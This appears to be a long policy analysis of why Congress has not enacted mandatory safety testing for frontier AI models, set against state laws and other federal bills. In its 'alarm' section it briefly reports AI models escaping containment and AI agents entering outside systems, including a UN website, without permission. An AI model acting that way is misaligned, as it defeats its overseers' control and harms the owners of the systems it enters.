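Fees could work for AI too. Six developers splitting $84 million would each pay $14 million, slightly more than Google's parent company spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Hiring would still be difficult because AI companies pay their researchers far more than the top ordinary federal salary that IFP uses, about $195,000. The FRONTIER Act would avoid some of this difficulty by giving the assessments to private organizations, but they would compete for the same small group of experts.

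### Thresholds, small companies and open-weight models

A fixed threshold can cover the wrong developers. A widely used AI chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach S. 2938's threshold of 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million, which few small companies can afford now. But if the price of computing halved every two years, the same training would cost about $17 million after six years, and the law would cover many more developers without any change in its wording.

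Governor Gavin Newsom of California made the opposite complaint when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, saying that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models while smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. Raising a compute threshold exempts small developers, but it also exempts more of these smaller models.

The FRONTIER Act's adjustable thresholds and size tiers address much of this. But the more freedom officials have to decide which companies the law covers, the more easily they can use it against a disfavored one. A drafter must therefore choose between a rule that becomes outdated and one that is easier to abuse, though requirements for public comment and court review can reduce the risk of abuse.

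Open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned numbers so that anyone can run them, are a harder case. The government can test one after release without a mandate, as CAISI did with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, but by then an order could not stop the model from spreading. A mandate would therefore help most if officials tested these models before release, which is also when it would burden their developers most. A university or small company that releases a model for free has no revenue from it to pay for delays. The FRONTIER Act's size limits would exempt most such developers from audits, though not from emergency orders.

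### How far these objections explain votes

Because there are no votes to examine, the best evidence of members' reasons is what they said and when. An objection a member raised before the federal bills existed is more likely to have shaped their position than one raised after a bill stalled.

In August 2024, before any member of Congress had introduced a federal mandate, eight House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, which a fellow Democrat had written. The group, which included Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, argued that the bill relied on testing standards that did not yet exist and could harm open-source developers. By 2026 Khanna was calling for the certification of new models and Peters had praised the FRONTIER Act. Both most likely meant what they said about timing and changed their minds as the technology advanced. But Khanna represents part of Silicon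 Valley, which may also have influenced his concern for developers.

Obernolte is the clearest example of a lawmaker proposing a mandate despite concerns about CAISI's capacity. He introduced the FRONTIER Act four weeks after calling the agency's funding insufficient, a shortage he regarded as something to fix.

Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican on the Commerce Committee, also valued the center's work. In a letter to White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked them to let CAISI keep testing models and publish its research where possible. Sponsors of a mandate would need Republicans like him to win a committee majority. But Budd praised voluntary partnerships with developers in the letter and did not indicate whether he would make testing compulsory.

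Ted Cruz opposed new burdens on AI companies before S. 2938 reached his committee, so he did not invent that view to justify delay. But he said the bill had not had a markup because there was no bipartisan agreement, and he did not criticize the tests. He called for independent judges in September 2026, a year after the bill reached the committee. At Hawley's hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst talked about competition with China and did not voice any doubts they may have had about the testing methods.

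A member who thought the science was too young could have supported work to improve it. The US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would do this through voluntary standards, evaluation tools and places to test models. The House Science Committee's unanimous vote shows that members of both parties will support government testing that developers are free to refuse. The committee was not voting on a mandate, so its vote does not show how many members would oppose one on principle.

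For most members of the Senate Commerce Committee, the record doesn't show whether they objected only to details of S. 2938, such as its lack of funding, 90-day deadline or fixed threshold, or wanted no mandate at all. Members have offered no amendments that would make this clear.

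## The Senate talks and the blocked bill of September 2026

In September 2026 several of these obstacles weakened. Leading AI companies asked Congress for a law. The Senate majority leader and the chair of the Commerce Committee were negotiating one with a senior Democrat. It would have overridden state laws, as Republican leaders wanted. But the Senate left for the midterm campaign without passing any bill on frontier models.

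### The alarm

The alarm grew out of what AI agents did that summer. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, for example by running programs and using websites. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their containment. Within days Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to a release from Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order any of these steps. These powers would help once someone had noticed a danger, whereas a testing law is meant to find it earlier.

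By August the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures it kept secret, as Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

In early September, a researcher resigning from Anthropic said that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and Gold reported that this had jolted some lawmakers into paying attention. In his post urging Congress to act before it adjourned, Chris Lehane of OpenAI asked for "meaningful action over policy perfection". Over a weekend in late September, reports emerged of AI agents getting into outside systems without permission. Gold's *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* (2026) links to reports that include one about OpenAI agents and a United Nations website, and another that OpenAI had halted training of its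 latest models.

The intrusions changed the debate more than the warnings did because they had already happened, whereas a senator could dismiss a forecast of extinction as overstated, as Speaker Johnson did. But they did not settle whether Congress should require testing. The companies had disclosed many of the incidents themselves, so opponents could argue that the voluntary system was finding problems, and supporters could answer that Congress was learning only what the companies chose to disclose.

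### What the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft would have done

Gold's sources said the bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were writing was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. They thought the senators might introduce it within a week. Reuters reported its main terms on September 11, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. Stan, summarizing that report on September 14, noted that the senators had published no text. The terms are therefore secondhand, and the senators were still changing them.

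The draft would have created a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A duty of care does not by itself require testing, but the senators were also debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of precautions, which a developer that had run no tests would have struggled to provide.

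The government could also have blocked the release of models it judged unsafe, and a company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The aides told Reuters that the extent of this power was still under discussion. If a blocking order took effect immediately, a company could win its case and still lose months of sales, but if the order had to wait for a ruling, the model could be in wide use before a judge decided. The FRONTIER Act handles this problem by making its orders temporary.

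The draft would have overridden state AI laws, though Reuters' sources did not say how many.

The senators had apparently agreed in outline on a power to block releases, the most drastic power in the bill. Their main dispute was over who would run the safety tests that would provide the evidence for using it. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, which would have made the bill an evaluation mandate. If developers had been allowed to test their own models and report the results, the bill would have been closer to a safety-plan law with a power to block releases.

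Cruz described the bill as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." Taken literally, this description leaves out the computer intrusions that had caused the alarm, though he may only have been giving examples. A bill limited to those threats would have been easier to defend to Republicans who feared general regulation of AI, but harder to present as a response to the summer's events.

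### How the talks stalled

When the Senate returned in mid-September, it had about two and a half weeks of work left before the campaign. On September 15, the day after Trump called the danger a hoax, Thune said he was still working with Klobuchar on what he considered the right approach. But he was unsure whether it would get "any traction", Roll Call reported. Aides said the draft built on S. 3312, which Thune and Klobuchar had taken through committee in 2024.

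Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations, although she had given feedback earlier. She opposed a light-touch approach, and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Her absence mattered because the bill needed Democratic votes on the floor, and other Democrats would probably have looked to her before accepting any text Klobuchar negotiated with Cruz.

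Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by September 16 the window for passing a law before the midterms had "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told them that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably during the lame-duck session too. He planned to seek unanimous consent that day for a smaller bill requiring a "kill switch" controlled by companies rather than the government.

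By the last week, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it relatively toothless. Early on September 29, Everett and Gold reported that Cruz and Klobuchar both considered their talks stalled. Cruz blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement but did not say whether the disagreement was with Klobuchar or with the Democrats whose votes she would have needed to secure.

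### Warner's request and Cruz's objection

Later that day Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill was so new that it had no number. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers.
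- Frontier developers would give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would also put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

The bill's 45-day waiting period is half as long as the 90-day review in the draft order that Trump refused to sign in May, and 15 days longer than the voluntary review he accepted in June. The bill would be an evaluation mandate if the board used its access to test models, which seems to be the purpose of the waiting period. Warner had proposed something similar in July. That bill's text, published by Senator Warner's office (2026), would create an AI Risk Board and has a section on testing frontier models before public release. It defines frontier models as those that perform well, or could be modified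 to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger security or public health. This definition avoids the problem of outdated thresholds in S. 2938, but a developer may not know whether the law covers its model until someone has tested it.

Warner told the Senate that he had pared the bill down as far as possible and that every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored it, argued that voluntary rules would fail because AI companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" were unlikely to put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, also supported the bill, pointing to the companies' recent disclosures while acknowledging that some had taken steps to reduce the risks.

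Cruz objected, which ended the attempt. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with Thune and Klobuchar. He said Warner's version would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of differing state laws, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He argued that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner" and that a strong bill needed both parties.

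His complaint about haste was reasonable. Warner was asking 99 other senators to create a new regulator with no hearing, no amendments and no recorded vote. The senators who spoke for the bill were all Democrats. Senators normally use unanimous consent for uncontroversial measures. Two of Warner's other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency, had passed the Senate by October 1, Belmore reports. Even a senator who only had doubts about a 45-day waiting period would have had good reason to object.

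But Cruz was in a weak position to complain about haste and secrecy, since he had not held a markup of S. 2938 in a year and still had not published his own draft.

The objection about judges is more substantial. Cruz may have wanted a judge to approve a blocking order before it took effect, as with a search warrant, or only to hear the company's appeal afterward. The draft Reuters described allowed a court challenge, and federal courts can already review most final agency decisions. If Cruz only wanted an appeal, Warner could have met the objection by adding a paragraph to the bill. Requiring advance approval would have changed the bill much more, because the government would have had to persuade a judge before it could stop a dangerous release.

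Warner probably did not expect his request to succeed. It still put an objection on the record five weeks before an election and gave Democrats a text to take into the next Congress. The failure is poor evidence of how senators would have voted, since a single objection was enough to block the request.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

While the Senate declined to take up Warner's bill, Trump had lunch with Johnson, several cabinet members and technology executives, including the heads of Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic. Afterward Johnson told reporters that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel". He promised further deliberation but no legislation, and praised a statement of principles from the industry. Two weeks earlier he had said that AI companies could regulate themselves and slow down on their own if they wanted to.

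The White House then released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the accord that Trump signed with six companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centered on independent audits and "robust internal controls". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that the standards are voluntary. Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution, in a way", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. When a reporter asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he answered that they were "outstanding people".

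The accord is not an evaluation mandate, because it imposes only a moral obligation, with no fines. It did weaken one argument against a mandate, since companies that have promised to hire outside auditors cannot easily call outside audits unworkable. The text also leaves room for a law, with the statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Thom Tillis had already favored having industry commitments first and a law later, and he now suggested that the industry's own rules might include some form of certification.

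In the short run, however, the accord probably made a law less likely. Johnson could point to audits without scheduling a vote on them. Republicans uneasy about AI could wait to see whether the companies kept their promises, and the accord set no deadline for making that judgment.

### The recess, the election and the lame-duck session

Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing his bill but expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 election. Schatz thought the Senate should return early if a catastrophic AI event occurred, and otherwise take up AI in the lame-duck session. A House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers on the same October day that Cantwell released her framework, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. By then, Democrats were preparing their own proposals for the next Congress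 rather than waiting for the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill.

Democrats then won both chambers. Their Senate gains included Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, as Senator Hickenlooper's office noted in the November letter to the candidates for Democratic leader. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, but technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. Smith thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the differences among state laws. The sell-off suggests that investors expected a less friendly Congress, though it's unclear whether they were worried about testing or about taxes, data centers and antitrust.

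The result gave the two parties opposite incentives on timing. Republicans who wanted preemption had until early January to pass it while they still controlled committees and floor time. The Democrats whose votes they needed could expect to control both within weeks. The drawback of waiting, for Democrats, was that models would go untested in the meantime, but it would remove Cruz and Johnson from the positions they had used to stop bills, though Trump would still be president.

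Congress also had little time. If opponents insist on every step, the Senate needs about a week of floor time to end debate twice, once on taking up a bill and once on the bill itself. The House would then have to pass the same text. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and if Congress has adjourned for good by then, an unsigned bill does not become law. Even if both chambers stayed formally in session until January 3, a bill that reached Trump after about December 22 could therefore fail because he didn't sign it, and Congress would have no veto to override.

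It is unclear whether the three senators have finished or published a text since their talks stalled. By early December, Democrats had shifted their attention to January. On December 4, the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the party as turning to the most serious dangers of AI.

### Whether the defense bill carries a duty to test

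The annual defense bill was the most plausible route left in December. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version, which Cooper and Burke compared in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In September, Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had tried to use the bill to exempt AI companies from antitrust law, which limits agreements among competitors. Such an exemption might make it easier for developers to coordinate on safety, but it would not require them to test their models.

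A new House text of the bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated December 8. Its nine divisions include ones on the State Department, intelligence agencies, water projects and forests, but none is named for AI. In the title on military research and testing, the only heading that mentions artificial intelligence is for a pilot program on data security tools.

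These headings suggest that the bill contains no major program for testing commercial models, since a new regulator would normally have its own title. A smaller testing requirement could still appear in the last division, "Other Matters," which could hold almost anything, or in the intelligence division, as part of a provision about models that threaten national security. It is therefore still uncertain whether the bill requires any developer to submit to testing.

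### The arithmetic of the 120th Congress

Democrats will hold between 51 and 56 Senate seats in January. They would need 60 votes to end debate on a mandate that Trump was willing to sign, and 67 to override his veto if every senator voted. The table shows how many Republican votes they would need if all Democrats voted together.

| Democratic seats | Republicans needed for 60 votes | Share of Senate Republicans | Republicans needed for 67 votes | Share of Senate Republicans |
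|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (current Senate) | 13 | 25% | 20 | 38% |
| 51 | 9 | 18% | 16 | 33% |
| 53 | 7 | 15% | 14 | 30% |
| 56 | 4 | 9% | 11 | 25% |

Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Jerry Moran are the three Republicans who have formally backed a mandate. If all three are in the next Senate and support the same bill, Democrats would have 59 votes with 56 seats, one short of the 60 needed, and 54 votes with 51 seats. Thune is an obvious person to ask for the sixtieth vote, but the preemption in his own draft would lose some Democratic votes.

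Democrats could also vote by a simple majority to change the Senate's practice so that 51 votes were enough to end debate. That would help only if Trump was willing to sign the bill, because overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate.

In the House, a united Democratic majority could pass a mandate alone. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes if all 435 members voted. Democrats would need 72 Republican votes with a bare majority of 218 seats, or 50 with 240 seats.

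Congress is therefore very unlikely to override a veto of a standalone bill that Trump strongly opposed. It overrode only one of the ten vetoes of his first term, when he rejected the defense bill for fiscal 2021, partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Republicans were willing to defy him over the military's budget, though not over a technology law. A testing requirement inside next year's defense bill would have the same protection against a veto, if the leaders of the armed services committees were willing to risk one over it.

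### What each explanation predicted for September

The explanations for Congress's inaction lead to different expectations for a month in which concern was high and a Republican-led bill was under negotiation.

| Explanation | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Divided committees | Other chairs would claim part of the draft or delay it | The talks stalled before any committee had a bill to claim |
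| One hostile chair | Cruz would refuse to work on federal duties for developers | He negotiated a draft with a power to block releases, but held no markup on it and stopped Warner's bill |
| Trump and the race with China | Republican leaders would avoid binding rules | Johnson did; Thune and Cruz kept negotiating after Trump's "hoax" post |
| State laws | Preemption would divide the negotiators | The draft included preemption, but the main reported dispute was over who tests |
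| Industry pressure | Developers would oppose a law | OpenAI asked for one; six companies signed a voluntary accord |
| A thin coalition | Many members would express concern, but few would support the same text | Supporters had at least four separate bills and drafts in the Senate |
| Flaws in the bills | Opponents would criticize the tests or the powers | Cruz criticized the board's power and the haste, but not the science |

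The events of September were the strongest evidence against the idea that too many committees were to blame. The chair with the best claim to the subject was working directly with the majority leader, who could have brought a bill straight to the floor. The events also weakened the simplest version of the industry explanation, since the most exposed company was publicly asking for a law. Companies may still have weakened the draft in private comments, or signed the accord partly to reduce the pressure for a statute, but there is little public evidence on either possibility.

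Trump's influence is harder to judge. The talks stalled two weeks after he attacked regulation, which is consistent with Republicans becoming afraid to support the bill. But neither Cruz nor Klobuchar blamed him, and the unresolved dispute over testing would have been enough to stop the bill by itself. His effect was clearer in the House, where Johnson repeated the case for self-regulation and stood beside Trump to announce the accord.

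The thin-coalition view fits best. Warner said every senator he had talked to wanted to do something, but Warner, Hawley, Kennedy and the three negotiators were each promoting a different text. The alarm gave members a reason to act but didn't help them agree on who should test a model, and the Senate had less than three weeks to settle that.

A bill had to get through several stages, which helps explain why so much could change without producing a law. Suppose a bill needed an agreed text, 60 senators, a House vote and a signature, and before the alarm had an independent 20 percent chance at each stage. Its overall chance would have been about one in 600. If the alarm had raised each chance to 50 percent, the overall chance would have been one in 16. These numbers are invented, and the real stages are not independent, because a president who supports a bill makes the other three stages much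 easier. In September the president did not support a bill. Even if the senators had settled their dispute over testing, their bill would have gone to a Speaker who had promised not to hold a vote.

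## How the explanations fare against laws that did pass

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar got an AI law through Congress sixteen months before their talks on frontier models stalled. Since that law passed, three states have enacted laws on frontier models, despite opposition from some of the companies that also lobby in Washington. Comparing these laws with the failed mandate and with two federal privacy bills that failed before Trump returned to office helps show which obstacles a bill can overcome.

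### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Social media companies and similar websites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in February 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April, with both "no" votes from Republicans, CBS News reported. Trump signed it on May 19.

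The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed despite facing some of the same difficulties as a testing mandate. It regulated very rich companies. It created a crime, normally a subject for the Judiciary committees, although the Commerce Committee handled it. Civil liberties groups warned that it could chill lawful speech or push services to scan encrypted messages, according to Biometric Update. Nearly every state already had a law on the subject, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk* criticizes the differences among those laws, as companies do with state AI laws.

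It helped that the bill's supporters could point to a specific victim. Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her school used AI to make fake images of her. In March 2025, she attended a White House roundtable that First Lady Melania Trump hosted to win support for the bill (Mithani, 2025). Members of Congress who wanted to vote no would have had to explain why to Berry and her parents.

The duty was also narrow. A platform has to act only after someone complains, and then it has a fixed number of hours to review one image and respond. Nobody has to develop a scientific method first. More than 120 organizations endorsed the bill, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, so senators did not have to choose between victims and industry.

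White House support is the easiest of these advantages to test, because Congress considered the bill twice. The Senate first passed it unanimously in December 2024, when Cruz was still the Commerce Committee's senior minority member (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Unanimously Passes Cruz-Klobuchar Bill Stopping AI ‘Revenge Porn’*). House Republican leaders did not bring it to a vote, and it expired. Deseret News (2025) gives Trump, who pushed hard for the bill in 2025, much of the credit for its passage that year. Mike Johnson was Speaker both times, but the House had only about a month to act in 2024 and most of two years in 2025. Trump's support probably sped up the bill's passage, but it may not have been essential.

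A sympathetic victim is not enough to get a bill passed. Bereaved parents also supported Hawley's GUARD Act on chatbots, but industry lobbied against it and it has stalled.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that Cruz and Johnson do not block every bill that imposes a duty on technology companies. It is much weaker evidence about testing requirements, because it faced no industry opposition, no hostile president and no fight over preemption. Any one of those differences could explain why it passed.

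### California's veto and the law that followed

California is a closer comparison because its legislators were writing rules for frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans, record their tests, take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have checked whether developers complied with the law, so even this bill did not quite require safety evaluations.

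Wiener softened SB 1047 in August 2024. Nathan Calvin, who worked for an advocacy group that supported the bill, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped plans for a new state regulator, removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. He also dropped a requirement that developers specify their tests before training a model, and instead asked them to keep records of specific tests before deployment. That last change was sensible because testers often decide what to try next based on what they have just found.

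The concessions did not win over Google, Meta or OpenAI, though Elon Musk joined Anthropic in cautiously supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model and did not consider whether the model was deployed in a high-risk setting. He left room for state regulation, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

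Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan that describes, among other things, how they assess models for dangerous capabilities. They must follow the plan and publish summaries of their assessments and results with each new model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but apparently they don't have to use any. The law sets no tests of its own and requires no outside audit.

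To get SB 53 passed, Wiener gave up most of what had made SB 1047 strict, including its liability for harm. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement too. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, still criticized it, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. The state Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

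Someone who took Newsom's veto message at face value would not have predicted that he would later sign SB 53. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 selects models by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and ignores what the models are used for. The two bills differed mainly in how much they required. Newsom had also received a report he had requested from outside experts, which SB 53 cites, so he may have changed his mind about thresholds.

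The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the lighter approach as a way to gather evidence. Under this approach, companies design their own practices and disclose what they find, and the state checks their claims. The report also predicts that California will need more capacity for evaluation.

California took a step in that direction on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, on verification organizations, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting certain audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes organizations that "can assess" AI models, which is weaker than requiring developers to allow the assessments. Connecticut and Virginia already had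 audit frameworks of this kind, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### New York's three versions, and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act shows the same trade more clearly, because legislators published each version. Early drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Neither was in the bill that the state Senate passed in June 2025, by what IAPP called a near-unanimous vote.

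The June text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was still fairly strict. It would have required large developers to describe their testing procedures in detail and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. It would also have barred them from deploying a model if deployment created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

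Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes with the sponsors. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws, and signed the final wording in March 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The replacement, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the June text and copies most of SB 53. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky deployments and the duty to keep test records that outsiders could use. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. In return, the sponsors got a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write further reporting rules,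 as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and large developers will pay for it.

By contrast, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois is the first state to require this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks compliance, as SB 1047 would have required. The audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

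The Illinois House passed the bill 110–0 and the Senate passed it 52–5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Democrats held 78 seats in the House, so at least 32 Republicans voted for it. This is some evidence that Republican legislators do not object to frontier safety rules as such, but it is limited because Illinois Republicans could not have stopped the bill and had little to gain by trying.

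State legislatures also have rules that make it harder to let a bill fail without a public decision. Most bills need only a simple majority, with no equivalent of the U.S. Senate's 60-vote threshold. In California, a bill that reaches the governor becomes law unless he vetoes it in time. Newsom therefore had to decide on SB 1047 and give his reasons in writing, whereas no one in Congress has had to do either for S. 2938.

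These state laws mostly require disclosure, and Congress has not passed a disclosure law for frontier models either. A law like SB 53 needs neither settled testing science nor a large staff at CAISI, so doubts about either would not have prevented Congress from passing it. The immaturity of the tests can therefore explain at most part of why Congress has not acted.

### The federal privacy bills

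Congress came close to passing a general data privacy law in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited the data companies could collect, allowed people to sue over some violations and overridden most state privacy laws. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 that July, a level of support no AI testing mandate has had.

Both "no" votes came from California Democrats, whose state had the strongest privacy law in the country. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, another Californian, said in September that the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's law, and the House never voted on it. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, withheld her support mainly because she considered the bill's enforcement too weak.

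In April 2024 Cantwell and the House committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, published a new version, the American Privacy Rights Act. Business groups disliked its provisions on lawsuits, and California officials again opposed preemption. The sponsors then removed protections against discrimination by algorithms, so civil rights groups withdrew their support. House Republican leaders also objected to the bill. In June the committee cancelled its vote on the bill minutes before it was due to start.

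President Biden had asked Congress for privacy legislation, so he was unlikely to veto either bill. Opponents also gave the race with China far less weight than it has in the debate over AI. Rivalry with China helped one privacy measure. In April 2024 Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries, after the House had approved the idea 414–0. Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the ban was a narrow rule against conduct that almost nobody would defend.

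### The cases side by side

The table shows which of six obstacles each bill faced. "Partly" means the obstacle was present but weak or divided. Several marks are judgment calls. For state bills, the second column refers to the governor.

| Case | Divided committees | President or governor opposed | Preemption dispute | Organized industry opposition | Small coalition | Doubts on the merits | Outcome |
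|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal privacy bill, 2022 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Committee approval, no floor vote |
| Federal privacy bill, 2024 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Cancelled committee vote |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2024 | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Passed the Senate only |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Law |
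| California SB 1047, 2024 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Veto |
| California SB 53, 2025 | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Law, without outside audits |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025–26 | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Law, without most testing duties |
| Illinois safety act, 2026 | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Law, with compliance audits |
| Federal evaluation mandates, 2025–26 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No vote in either chamber |

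Nine cases are too few to measure how much each obstacle matters. Six obstacles, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and most of those combinations never occurred. The obstacles also tend to appear together. A strict duty gives companies a reason to organize, gives critics something specific to attack and makes cautious members less willing to sign on, so a bill with one of these problems usually has the other two. The federal mandates faced nearly all the obstacles at once, so the table alone can't show which one was decisive.

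The cases are more useful for refuting claims that something was necessary, because one counterexample is enough. For instance, committee overlap was about the same for the TAKE IT DOWN Act as for the privacy bills, so it can't explain why one passed and the others failed. The 2024 version of that act faced almost no obstacles and still expired, which shows that even a popular bill can fail simply because the House does not get to it in time.

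### Whether a hostile president was necessary

Bills can fail without presidential opposition. Both privacy bills and S. 3312, the Thune–Klobuchar bill, failed under a president who wanted a law.

Trump's opposition may still be enough to block a law. In none of these cases did Congress pass a technology law against a president's wishes, so they aren't evidence that supporters would succeed while Trump opposed them. The states are a poor guide because a president can't veto a state law. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said of SB 53 that "we don't want California to set the rules for AI across the country", and a Democratic governor signed it anyway. In Utah, where Republicans control the legislature, Doug Fiefia's bill failed after a letter from the White House. That is only one case, but it suggests that Trump's opposition matters most where his own party controls the vote, as it has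 in Congress since January 2025.

### Whether preemption was the real dispute or a pretext

The privacy bills show that disagreement over preemption can by itself stop a bill. In 2022, members of both parties had already accepted detailed duties for companies, and the Californians who objected clearly wanted strong privacy rules. They did not want to lose the good law their state already had. Lori Trahan's critics made much the same argument in 2026.

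It is harder to judge whether opponents of AI regulation are equally sincere about preemption. If conflicting state laws were their only complaint, they should have had little objection to California's frontier law, which was the first in the country and had no others to conflict with. Trade groups still opposed it. Chamber of Progress warned that it would drive investment to places with "less burdensome and conflicting frameworks", objecting to the burden as well as the conflict. The Business Software Alliance focused more on conflict between laws when it opposed the 2026 audit laws, saying that they would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing.

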